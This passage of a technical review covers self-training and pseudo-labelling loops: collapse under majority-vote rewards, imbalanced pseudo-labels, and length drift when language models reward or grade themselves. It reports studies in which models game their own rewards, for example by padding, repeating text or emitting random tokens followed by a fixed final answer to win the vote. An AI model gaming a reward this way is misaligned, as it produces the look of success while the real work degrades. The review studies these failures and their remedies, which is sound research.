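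Suppose half of the questions have a logit of 0.5 and the other half −0.5. Their drifts cancel and $v$ stays where it is. Now suppose that random noise in training raises every logit by 0.1. The questions at 0.6 have a drift of 0.067, and those at −0.4 have a drift of −0.047. The average drift is now about 0.01, so $v$ moves further towards "yes" and raises the logit of every question, including those where "no" was more likely.

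If the logits had started at 2 and −2, the same noise would have produced drifts of 0.076 and −0.084. Their average would be negative, so $v$ would move back.

A shared bias can therefore grow only while the model is undecided on enough questions. Training also makes the model more certain of its answer to each question, which eventually stops the growth. With more questions, each gets a smaller share of the training, so the model takes longer to become certain and the shared bias has more time to grow.

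### The critical number of questions

Let $a$ be the distance of every logit from zero at the start, and $F^* = 0.096$ the drift at its peak. Before the questions leave the uncertain range, the shared push grows by a factor of about

$$\left(\frac{F^*}{F(a)}\right)^{\lambda^2 N}$$

If noise gives the push an initial size of $\delta$, it has to grow by roughly $1/\delta$ to overturn the answers on one side. The critical number of questions is then

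$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

For $a = 0.5$, the starting drift is 0.058. The peak drift is 1.67 times as large, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.514. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the growth factors are:

| Questions | Growth of a small shared push |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 times |
| 500 | 13 times |
| 1,000 | 170 times |
| 2,000 | 29,000 times |

The largest figures only indicate how easily the push would win, since the formula stops applying once the push is large.

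The theory gives only a rough estimate of $\delta$, so Ding used simulations to find how much growth it takes to tip the balance. The required growth was a factor of about 14, which has a logarithm of about 2.64. This gives a critical number of 2.64 / (0.01 × 0.514), or about 514 questions. In simulations with these settings, the tipping point was 536. These simulations helped to set the 2.64, so the close match is not an independent test.

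Trying the same constant with other strengths of the shared parameter is a better test. With $\lambda = 0.28$, the formula gives 66 questions, and the simulated threshold was 60. With $\lambda = 0.035$, it gives about 4,200, and the simulated threshold was 5,750. Ding attributes the difference to the initial noise, which also depends on $\lambda$.

In the simulations, the initial majority answer was correct for 80% of the questions. With more than the critical number of questions, the model's reward for agreeing with itself rose to 0.999 while its accuracy fell to 50%, because it gave every question the same answer. With fewer, accuracy stayed near 80%, so the model kept its individual errors, but they didn't spread.

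Starting confidence made a large difference. When all the logits started outside the uncertain range, no answers changed, even with thousands of questions and training ten times as long. But with 30% of the questions undecided at the start and the rest confident, the model still collapsed at around 14,700 questions. Batch size mattered much less. A batch 16 times as large only about doubled the number of questions at which the model collapsed.

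Training on one question can also help prevent collapse if it makes the model more certain of its existing answers to the others, because all the answers then leave the uncertain range sooner. When Ding added such an effect at half the strength of the shared parameter, no simulation with up to 32,768 questions collapsed.

### A network with and without a shared direction

A real network has no single parameter $v$, but some changes to its parameters move many answers in the same direction. To test whether these *shared directions* cause collapse, Ding trained small transformers to compare the sum of three digits with the sum of three others. The networks trained first on correct answers, until they were 82% to 92% accurate, and then on their own majority votes.

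One version of the network has its shared direction removed. It processes the six digits as given and again with the two halves swapped, then subtracts one result from the other, so any change that raises both results equally cancels out. Ding then restored a shared direction by adding a single trainable number to every output. A run counted as collapsed if more than three quarters of the training problems ended up with the same answer.

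| Added shared direction | Collapsed runs |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 168 |
| Weak | 132 of 168 |
| Strong | 335 of 336 |

The zero is partly due to the network's design. Swapping the halves always reverses the network's answer, so over all possible inputs it must give both answers equally often, whatever it learns. The runs with the added number are more informative. The reward favoured neither answer, yet training moved that number far enough to override what the network had learned about the digits.

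An ordinary transformer, which has a strong shared direction of its own, also collapsed more often when trained on more problems. In one version, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six did with 512 or more. Making the network's initial answers less certain increased the number of collapses, as the theory predicts.

The theory was much worse at predicting individual outcomes. Ding measured the shared direction in each network before self-training and used it to predict whether most runs would collapse. The predictions were right in 71% of cases, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. They were better at ranking risk, with an AUROC of 0.87 for separating runs that collapsed from runs that didn't.

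The theory wrongly predicted stability in 43 cases where most runs collapsed, and made the opposite error only once. One network was so confident at the start that the theory predicted a shared push would barely grow, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. In some networks the strength of the shared direction changed quickly during training, which the predictions did not allow for. That doesn't explain the collapses in this network, because its measurements changed little.

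### Balanced answers can still be wrong

Ding also tried to prevent the collapse with an *entropy bonus* on the answers to a whole batch. The bonus is $\beta H(\bar{p})$, where $\bar{p}$ is the average probability of "yes" over the batch and

$$H(\bar{p}) = -\bar{p}\ln\bar{p} - (1-\bar{p})\ln(1-\bar{p})$$

The bonus is largest when $\bar{p}$ is 50%. The model's predictions can therefore be certain for each question and still receive the full bonus, as long as "yes" and "no" are equally frequent. The entropy bonus in Sumit and colleagues' experiment instead made individual predictions less certain.

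According to the theory, any $\beta$ above 0.5 stops a shared push towards one answer. This held in the simulations, where accuracy stayed at about 78%. In the transformer, seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of 24 collapsed with $\beta$ at 0.5 or more. But the accuracy of those 24 runs was close to chance.

Many of the network's answers had moved together in another way. Some parameter changes push half of the problems towards one answer and half towards the other, using a rule unrelated to the task. Such a rule gives balanced answers, so the bonus doesn't discourage it. Ding compared the final answers with simple features of the digits, and no feature matched more than 58% of the answers.

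Length could pose the same difficulty. If a recogniser's transcripts were too short for some recordings and too long for others, their average length could still be right, and a correction based only on the average would miss the errors. Hsu and colleagues' length window avoids this by setting separate limits for each recording.

### Language models with more training problems

Ding's theory builds on an observation by He and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on its own majority votes. They used between 32 and 16,384 mathematics problems, with 600 updates in every run. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the model's agreement with itself kept rising while its answers became less accurate. The results for 32, 128 and 512 problems held over three random seeds.

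More data made training less stable. The number of updates was fixed at 600 and each used 32 problems, so each problem came up 600 times in a set of 32 but only about 37 times in a set of 512. Parameters that affect all problems received 600 updates in either case. In Ding's terms, individual answers in the smaller set had more time to settle before a shared push could overturn them.

He and colleagues similarly suggest that a small set of problems lets the model learn isolated answers, while a large one changes its general behaviour. They measured the *KL divergence*, which shows how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. After 600 updates, it was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

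They also trained the model on 32 problems for which its most common answer was usually wrong. After about 100 updates, none of the majority answers were correct, and the model was growing more certain of them. Its scores on two sets of competition problems still improved, so the errors in the pseudo-labels apparently did not spread to other problems.

These results fit Ding's account, but nobody has measured a shared direction in this model and shown that it caused the collapse. The similarity between Ding's 514 questions and the threshold somewhere between 128 and 512 is a coincidence, since 514 depends on the values chosen for $\lambda$ and $a$.

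### Stopping early as a shared direction

Ding suggests that $v$ could represent "a bias toward short answers" in a language model, or a preferred format or number, but the experiments didn't involve length or pretrained language models.

The end-of-sequence token (EOS) is still a good candidate for a shared parameter that spreads the bias. Shi and colleagues' translation models preferred empty outputs far less often when each sentence length had its own end token, which in effect replaced one shared parameter with many separate ones. The models learned from human translations, so the result shows that EOS carries a bias between examples but not that self-training makes the bias grow.

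Majority voting also differs from the speech loop because neither answer has an advantage in Ding's model, and random noise determines which one comes to dominate. In local prior matching, the language model favours truncated transcripts whenever they enter the beam, so the updates push EOS in the same direction from the start. The bias can then grow without a chance imbalance, and the formula for the critical number doesn't apply.

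### Classes that attract too many pseudo-labels

*Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a shared bias in the labels that CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, gave to ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are roughly equal in size, but CLIP assigned more than 3,500 pictures to one class, about three times as many as that class contains.

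Wang and colleagues found a similar imbalance with FixMatch, a common self-training method that keeps only confident pseudo-labels. The labelled and unlabelled pictures were evenly divided among the classes, so the imbalance didn't come from the data. They attribute much of it to classes that look alike. For example, FixMatch often labelled ships as planes, and each of these mistakes made it more likely to label the next ship as a plane.

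A student trained with FixMatch on CLIP's labels reached 55.7% accuracy on ImageNet, below CLIP's own 59.6%. With a correction for the imbalance, a student of the same design reached 68.3%. Comparing the two students is more reliable than comparing either one with CLIP, which is a different model.

A stricter confidence threshold didn't remove the imbalance. When Wang and colleagues kept only pseudo-labels with a confidence of at least 95%, more than 60 classes had none. The remaining pseudo-labels were more accurate, however, and combining a strict threshold with the correction produced the best student.

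### Correcting the proportions

A simple remedy is *distribution alignment*, which *ReMixMatch* (2019) introduced. It compares the model's average prediction on unlabelled pictures with the class proportions in the labelled data, and adjusts every pseudo-label accordingly:

$$q'(y) \propto q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{\tilde{p}(y)}$$

Here $q(y)$ is the model's probability for class $y$, $p(y)$ is the share of that class in the labelled data, and $\tilde{p}(y)$ is the running average of the model's predictions for that class.

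Suppose ten classes are equally common, but the model on average gives planes 20% of its probability and ships 5%. For one picture it gives "plane" 50%, "ship" 40% and the other classes 10% in total. Alignment halves the weight of "plane" and doubles that of "ship". After rescaling, "ship" has 69% and "plane" 22%, so the pseudo-label changes from "plane" to "ship".

Alignment corrects the bias that all the pictures share. It doesn't determine whether a given picture shows a ship, so it will sometimes change a correct label. It also needs the correct class proportions. If the unlabelled pictures really contained twice as many planes, alignment would create the kind of bias it is meant to remove.

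Wang and colleagues avoid relying on known proportions. They subtract a multiple of the logarithm of the model's average prediction from each class's logit:

$$f'_y(x) = f_y(x) - c\,\log \tilde{p}(y)$$

If the classes are equally common, $c = 1$ gives the same result as distribution alignment. They use a milder correction, $c = 0.5$, which would give "ship" 55% and "plane" 35% in the example. They also change the loss so that the classes the model favours too much can't crowd out the others.

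On CIFAR-10 with only four labelled pictures per class, FixMatch reached 86.1% accuracy. Correcting the logits raised this to 93.3%, and the change to the loss raised it to 94.6%. The method also raised accuracy from 72.1% to 83.5% when the labelled classes were very unequal in size but the unlabelled ones were equal. Too strong a correction reduced the benefit.

### Where the bias is stored

In a simple classifier, part of the shared bias is easy to locate in the *bias terms*. The classifier multiplies a picture's features by a set of weights, then adds a bias term for each class, which is the same for every picture. *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) found higher bias terms for common classes than for rare ones. When training sampled the rare classes more heavily, the order reversed, which suggests that the heavier sampling had overcorrected.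 The paper's method therefore adjusts the bias terms directly during prediction.

Takahashi analysed this mathematically for two overlapping groups of points in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (2022). Over many rounds, self-training found a good direction for the boundary between them if the first classifier was at least somewhat informative. But when one group was larger than the other, the bias term could be wrong relative to the weights, which put the boundary in the wrong place.

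As a remedy, Takahashi kept the bias term at its initial value and moved gradually from soft labels to hard ones. In the calculations, self-training with these changes performed almost as well as training on the true labels, even with very unequal groups. Ding also suggested freezing output biases to weaken a shared direction, but didn't test this.

Freezing the bias term keeps whatever error it had at the start. In *Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues distinguish between bias that comes from the learning problem itself and bias added by training on wrong pseudo-labels. Freezing the bias term can limit only the added bias.

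### Unequal classes

When some classes really are rare, the loop starts out biased, because the first teacher has already learned to favour the common ones. *CReST* (2021) addresses this by keeping a larger share of the pseudo-labels for rare classes. If the largest class has 100 times as many examples as the smallest, it keeps every pseudo-label for the smallest. The risk of keeping them all is reduced because a classifier that is biased against a class tends to predict it only when the evidence is strong, so those labels are more often right.

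Recent methods still use known class proportions to constrain a model's predictions. *Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) adds a penalty when the predictions for a batch depart from the overall proportions. The penalty is particularly effective when labels are scarce.

*RBMatch* (2026) applies the idea to finding buildings in images, where most pixels are background. It already gives building pixels extra weight, but it bases that weight on its own pseudo-labels, which may contain too few buildings. To correct for this, it multiplies the weight by

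$$\rho = \min\left(\frac{\pi_1/\hat{\pi}_1}{\pi_0/\hat{\pi}_0},\; 3\right)$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the shares of building and background pixels in the trusted labels, and $\hat{\pi}_1$ and $\hat{\pi}_0$ are their shares in the pseudo-labels. If buildings cover 20% of the labelled pixels but only 10% of the pseudo-labelled ones, their weight rises by a factor of 2.25. The limit of 3 prevents a temporary error in the estimated shares from causing too large a correction.

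## Length changes in language models that reward themselves

When a language model rewards its own answers, how it computes the reward largely determines whether they get shorter or longer. A reward based on the probability of the whole answer makes answers shorter. A reward that averages the model's confidence over the tokens can make answers repetitive. Models that read and grade their own answers have mostly ended up writing longer ones.

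In all these cases the reward acts as a selection step, so any preference about length can compound from round to round.

### Five rewards on the same problems

In 2026, He and colleagues compared five rewards that a model can compute without knowing the correct answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition mathematics problems, and tuned the settings separately for each reward.

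In the formulas below, a solution has $m$ tokens, $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$, and $\pi_t$ is the model's distribution over possible tokens at that step. $H$ is entropy, and $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability.

| Reward | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $\prod_t p_t$ | Overly short answers |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_t \log p_t$ | Repetition |
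| Average negative entropy | $-\frac{1}{m}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | Repetition |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{m}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, \pi_t)$ | Slow decline |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one, otherwise 0 | Slow decline |

Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, and the model then adds 200 tokens of repeated text, each with a probability of 99%. This padding lowers the product of the probabilities to 13% of its earlier value, but raises the average log-probability from −0.105 to −0.058. Of these two measures, padding therefore increases the reward only if the reward is the average.

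When the reward is the product of the token probabilities, useful text lowers it too. If each token has a probability of 90%, leaving out 100 tokens of working multiplies the reward by about 38,000. In He and colleagues' run, the model grew more certain as its answers became too short.

The entropy reward has the same weakness as the average log-probability. When a model repeats a phrase, it assigns the next token a probability close to one, so the entropy at that step is close to zero.

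He et al. suggest that averaging the log-probabilities would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. But that average is one of the two rewards that led to repetition in their comparison, so using it could replace one length problem with another.

The majority vote avoided both of these problems, probably because it compares only the final answers.

The slow decline under self-certainty is harder to explain. This reward measures how far the model's distribution is from uniform, and He and colleagues consider it a gentler way to sharpen a model than raising the probability directly. But it is an average over tokens, so confident repetition should score well. The decline may be slow partly because the reward had less effect overall. In their tuning experiments, it was unusually stable but brought only limited improvement.

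### Tuning delays the collapse

On three sets of competition problems, training on majority votes at first matched or beat training on the correct answers, but accuracy later fell. He and colleagues found this rise and fall with all five rewards, although the timing varied.

Some settings greatly affected how soon training collapsed. Majority-vote training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 solutions per problem, but remained stable for a full pass through the data with eight. Splitting each batch of 64 problems into single-problem updates caused a collapse within 20 steps, because the later updates used rewards that the model had computed before the earlier updates changed it. A penalty for moving away from the original model delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

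He and colleagues then combined the most stable settings and trained for longer. The model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They take this as evidence that the reward itself causes the collapse, rather than the tuning. The evidence supports this for large sets of problems, but models trained on the small sets in their dataset-size experiment did not collapse.

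The starting model also matters. In a test of seven models, using settings that speed up collapse, majority-vote training lasted between 14 and 195 steps before almost none of the rewards matched the correct ones. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers. Larger models did not always last longer, as the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model outlasted the 4-billion-parameter version.

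### One problem at a time

The early gains could mean that the model corrects its mistakes, or that it becomes more consistent on problems it could already solve. To find out which, He and colleagues chose 25 problems at random and trained a fresh copy of the model on each one for 100 passes, with the average log-probability as the reward. They then checked the answers each copy produced using greedy search.

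In 22 of the 25 runs, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more certain of it. The answer went from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one.

The result depended mostly on whether the highest-reward solution was usually correct. In the two runs that improved, the greedy answer was wrong at first, but the highest-reward solution was right most of the time, and training moved the model towards it. In the run that got worse, the highest-reward solution alternated between right and wrong.

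Training on wrong solutions could still help with other problems. He and colleagues selected six problems for which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong, trained the model on each separately, and tested it on the two problems that had improved earlier. The model went from wrong to right on both. The reward had made it more confident in general, and on these two problems its most confident solutions were usually correct.

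### The original probability reward

The product of token probabilities comes from Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*. They started from majority voting and asked what it optimises. Their answer was agreement between samples, which for whole solutions is the probability that two independent samples are identical:

$$F = \sum_y p(y \mid x)^2$$

The square gives extra weight to probable outputs, which are often short. In the earlier example, a three-word reply has a probability of 1% and 10,000 longer replies share the other 99%. The short reply makes up 1% of the samples but just over half of $F$, so raising its probability is an easy way to increase the objective.

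Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, for only 10 or 20 steps on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US school competition, without giving it the answers. Accuracy rose from 13.3% to 26.7% on those problems and from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems.

They present the shorter answers as a benefit. Under the heading "Emergent Behavior", they report that the model learned to find answers early and avoid redundant reasoning. They give examples but do not measure how much shorter the answers became. He and colleagues' longer run suggests a less favourable interpretation. The same reward eventually made answers too short to be useful, although after only 10 or 20 steps a model may have lost just some padding.

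The probability reward may not even have caused the shorter answers. Li and colleagues' algorithm uses a smoothed loss:

$$-\sum_y \big(p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x) + \alpha\big)\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model, and $\alpha$ is a constant such as 0.1. For a 300-token solution, $p_{\text{old}}$ reaches 0.1 only if the tokens have an average probability above 99.2%. Most long solutions would have a far smaller $p_{\text{old}}$, so nearly all of the weight comes from $\alpha$ and every sampled solution counts about equally. This makes the training close to ordinary self-training on samples, with little direct preference for short ones.

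### Majority votes that end in one answer

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) studied majority voting with a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.

At its peak, the trained model was about twice as accurate on unseen competition problems as the starting model. On two of the three training sets, this matched the peak from training on the correct answers. On the harder DAPO problems, it reached about 75% of the final result of training on correct answers, and then accuracy collapsed. The peak came after 400 to 600 steps, before the model had seen every problem once.

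After the collapse, the model responded to nearly every problem with an essentially random string of tokens followed by the same final answer, which earned the full reward. The vote counts only the final answer, so the text before it doesn't have to make sense.

Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to keep the early gains:

- **Stopping early:** They held out 1% of the DAPO problems, with correct answers, to find the best point to stop. Accuracy peaked at almost the same step on all the test sets.
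- **Fixed labels:** The starting model voted once on every problem, and training used those labels throughout. This was much more stable and about as accurate as updating the votes.
- **Easier problems:** They kept the third of the problems on which the starting model did best, or on which its votes agreed most. Training then continued for three passes without a collapse.

The result with fixed labels resembles that of the speech experiment with a fixed teacher.

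### Models that grade their own answers

Many requests, such as those for advice, have no single final answer to vote on. A model can instead read its own answers and grade each one. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses this training mathematically, using an answer's log-probability under the current model to represent its grade. The log-probability ranks answers exactly as the probability reward does, and because it is a sum over tokens, it tends to be higher for short answers. In practice, models that grade by reading have usually given higher grades to longer answers.

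The best-known experiment is by Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023 that is far behind current ones, and first trained it on human-written answers and examples of grading. This model wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer out of five, three times. They paired the highest- and lowest-graded answers and trained the model on these pairs with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The new model then repeated the process with its own answers and grades.

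Yuan and colleagues tested each model against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares two models' answers to 805 prompts. AlpacaEval measures answer length in characters.

| Model | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 1,092 | 9.9% |
| After one round | 1,552 | 15.4% |
| After two rounds | 2,552 | 20.4% |

The answers grew by 42% in the first round and 64% in the second. The second round also used more training pairs (6,942 instead of 3,964), so the faster growth doesn't necessarily mean that the preference for length was getting stronger.

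The grading instructions may have contributed to the increase in length, because they give points for covering a substantial part of the question and for answering it comprehensively, which often takes more words. The last point requires an answer without extraneous information, but a model that has already given a long answer four points may not apply that condition strictly.

The model also became a slightly better judge, ranking pairs of answers in the same order as people 78.7% of the time at first and 81.7% after two rounds. Its answers still grew longer despite this general improvement. Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers tend to receive higher estimates of quality and that length may explain part of the higher win rates.

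*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a variant in which the model grades each step of a mathematical solution instead of the whole answer. Models with 72 billion parameters used fewer steps as training went on, but each step became longer. Whether the model grades steps or whole answers can therefore affect where the extra text appears.

### Choosing shorter answers of similar quality

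*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports that choosing the highest-graded answer each time leads to a "length explosion" and attributes this to the judge's preference for long answers. Its remedy is to treat answers with similar grades as equally good and choose among them by length.

If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest grades for a prompt, the top tier contains all answers with a grade of at least

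$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min}$$

where $\rho$ sets the width of the tier. The preferred answer is the shortest one in this tier, and the rejected answer is the longest one in a bottom tier of the same width. Suppose the grades run from 3.8 to 4.8 and $\rho$ is 0.4. The top tier then starts at 4.4, so a 1,900-character answer with a grade of 4.5 is preferred to a 2,600-character answer with a grade of 4.8.

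The experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four rounds and added a third role, in which the model judges its own judgements and learns to judge better. Answers averaged 1,943 characters before these rounds and 2,003 after them, or 2,212 when the last round used no length control.

Training the model as a judge also strengthened its preference for high grades. When it compared two judgements of the same answer, it preferred the one with the higher grade 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left less of the scale to distinguish good answers from better ones. The model also preferred longer judgements, so the experiment needed a separate length filter for judgements.

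Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, avoid written grades. They use the fact that a model trained with DPO contains a reward, which compares its probabilities with those of the *reference model*, the version from before that training:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{ref}}}$$

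Here $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ a constant. This reward comes from the model's own probabilities, but it favoured long answers. The preferred answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the likely cause is human annotators' liking for verbose answers. But in the preference data their models had trained on, the preferred and rejected answers were almost equally long on average. Another explanation comes from the formula. If the trained model writes the answers itself, it tends to choose tokens to which it gives more probability than the reference model does, so the terms in the sum are positive on average. A longer answer has more of these terms, so its total tends to be higher.

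To remove the bias, Chen and colleagues subtract $\alpha |y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters. They search for the $\alpha$ that makes the preferred and rejected answers as close as possible in average length. With $\alpha = 0.023$, the difference fell from 1,031 characters to −21. The correction needs no human labels, but it assumes that better answers should not be longer on average.

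Answers can also grow longer when a separate model judges them, so an outside judge helps only if it doesn't share the bias. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a similar loop in which a separate reward model ranked the answers. Without a length penalty, the answers averaged 5,600 in length by the third round, almost three times the average for GPT-4's answers, and some contained meaningless repetition.

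### How much of the extra length is useful?

Longer answers can be better because they contain more information, so growth in length doesn't prove bias. Answers from Yuan and colleagues' model averaged 1,092 characters at first, compared with about 2,000 for GPT-4. Some of the increase to 1,552 may well have been useful. The later increase to 2,552, which exceeds GPT-4's average, is harder to justify that way.

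A *length-controlled win rate* helps to separate the two effects. It is a statistical estimate of how often a model would win if both models' answers were equally long. *Meta-Rewarding* gives both kinds of win rate for Yuan and colleagues' method, starting from Llama 3 and with different settings in the fourth round:

| Length control | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
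|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,063 | 36.1% | 34.7% |
| $\rho = 0.1$ | 2,005 | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| $\rho = 0.3$ | 1,806 | 32.0% | 35.8% |

The model won more comparisons without length control, but the advantage disappeared after adjustment for length. The extra 257 characters between the first and last rows therefore seem to have made the judge favor the model's answers more often without improving them. Simply discarding answers longer than 2,500 characters worked less well, with a length-controlled win rate of 32.9%.

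The results of all four rounds suggest that self-rewarding also improves content. With length control at $\rho = 0.1$ in the last round, the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5% to 35.5% over the whole experiment, while the answers grew by only 3%. Most of that gain can't come from length, but it could come from other features that GPT-4 rates highly, such as a certain style, because GPT-4 is also the judge in this test.

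The evidence from human judges is more limited. Yuan and colleagues compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and also preferred the later models. But their comparison doesn't show whether they preferred the content or the length. The model that wrote longer answers did slightly worse on several standard tests with fixed answers. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds.

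Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, separated length from correctness more directly. They produced a short correct solution, a long correct solution and an incorrect solution to each of a set of school mathematics problems. The short correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the long correct ones 477. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is short or long.

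All five reward models failed this check. An older model usually picked the correct solution when that solution was long but did no better than chance when it was short, so the model was probably responding to length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had trained them on data meant to remove the preference for long answers and apparently overcorrected.

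These are separate reward models rather than language models grading themselves, but the result is evidence against a general rule that judges prefer long answers. A training loop that used one of the newer reward models could drift towards short answers.

### Making answers shorter on purpose

Long reasoning takes computing time, and much of it may be unnecessary. Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) used self-training to shorten models' reasoning in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A model's solutions to the same problem vary in length, so they sampled several and trained the model on short correct ones. They also put examples of concise reasoning in the prompt, which made short solutions more common among the samples.

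With both methods combined, the models used 30% fewer output tokens on average, and average accuracy stayed the same. The tests covered five model families and two sets of math problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. Here the selection step is designed to favor short outputs, and the correctness check limits the damage because a solution that stops before reaching the answer can't become a training target.

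### When the short solutions are correct but training on them does harm

Correct answers are not always enough protection. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied a method in which the teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher sees the solution to the problem. This is a form of *self-distillation*. The student writes an answer, and at every token the training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. With $c$ for the solution, the loss is

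$$\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Vert\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens the student has written so far. Only the student's side of the comparison changes during an update.

Giving the teacher the solution changes how it reasons. Kim and colleagues chose 100 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model, solved only some of the time, and varied the information in its prompt. They counted how often ten words that often express uncertainty appeared, including "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps".

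| Added to the problem | Correct | Average tokens | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A solution the model had written after seeing the full one | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then trained the model on 800 correct solutions from each extreme. Training on solutions written without help, which were about 12,000 tokens long, hardly changed its performance. Training on solutions written while the model could see the full solution, which were about 2,000 tokens long, lowered its accuracy from 54.8% to 20.2% on AIME 2024 and from 92.2% to 65.5% on MATH500.

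Every training solution was correct, so a filter that removes wrong answers would have kept them all. Kim and colleagues attribute the harm to what the short solutions leave out. A model that already has the solution doesn't need to try an approach, express doubt about it and go back. A student model that copies this style stops doing these things, even though it still has to find the solution by itself.

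Several of the same researchers report a similar result in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026). They trained two models on 800 correct, self-generated solutions that contained no expressions of uncertainty. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 6.7% for one model and from 16.7% to 3.3% for the other. The test has only 30 problems, so those drops amount to two and four problems and are weaker evidence than the larger declines in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

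The token-by-token version of self-distillation also reduced the DeepSeek model's performance, by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on another competition set. Ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers slightly improved performance on both.

To test their explanation, Kim and colleagues added a penalty for the ten uncertainty words to ordinary training. Solutions became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than with self-distillation. This supports their explanation, but the penalty changed length as well as wording, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of having less space to work through the problem.

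In most of these experiments, the teacher was a frozen copy of the original model. When the teacher instead moved 5% of the way towards the student at each update, solutions shortened more sharply and performance fell further. As the student learned to reason more briefly, so did the next teacher. This is the same kind of feedback as in the speech experiment, although here the teacher was given a correct solution throughout.

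However, Kim and colleagues point to earlier results in which self-distillation made answers to chemistry questions shorter and more accurate. The training questions covered only six types of problem, and the test used the same six. A model can learn a direct method for a familiar type of problem and skip the exploration.

Kim and colleagues tested this idea by training the model Qwen3-8B on sets of 1 to 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made solutions up to eight times shorter. With 512, it fell behind ordinary reinforcement learning. The smallest training sets harmed performance on unseen competition problems the most. With majority votes, however, He and colleagues had found that small sets were the safe ones, so a small training set does not always protect against drift.

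The same idea may explain why Munkhbat and colleagues could shorten reasoning without losing accuracy on average. Their models wrote the short solutions without seeing the answer, so they could find each solution unaided. The reasoning also became only 30% shorter, whereas one of Kim and colleagues' two sets of training solutions was more than 80% shorter than the other.

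## Filtering labels before they are reused

Munkhbat and colleagues could discard wrong solutions because their mathematics problems had known answers. Unlabelled speech has no answers to check against, so a filter has to rely on indirect signs that a transcript is wrong, such as a repeated phrase, low confidence or disagreement with another recogniser. Each sign accompanies only some kinds of error, and the student learns the errors the filter misses.

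### Rules for truncated and repeated text

Kahn and colleagues built their filters around two common failures of recognisers that write token by token: stopping early and looping. They tackled early stopping during the beam search. The search gave a bonus for every token, and it could end a transcript only where

$$\log P(\text{EOS}) > \gamma \cdot \max_{c \neq \text{EOS}} \log P(c)$$

Here $c$ is any other token, and $\gamma$ is a constant tuned on development recordings. The probability of EOS has to exceed the probability of the most likely other token raised to the power $\gamma$.

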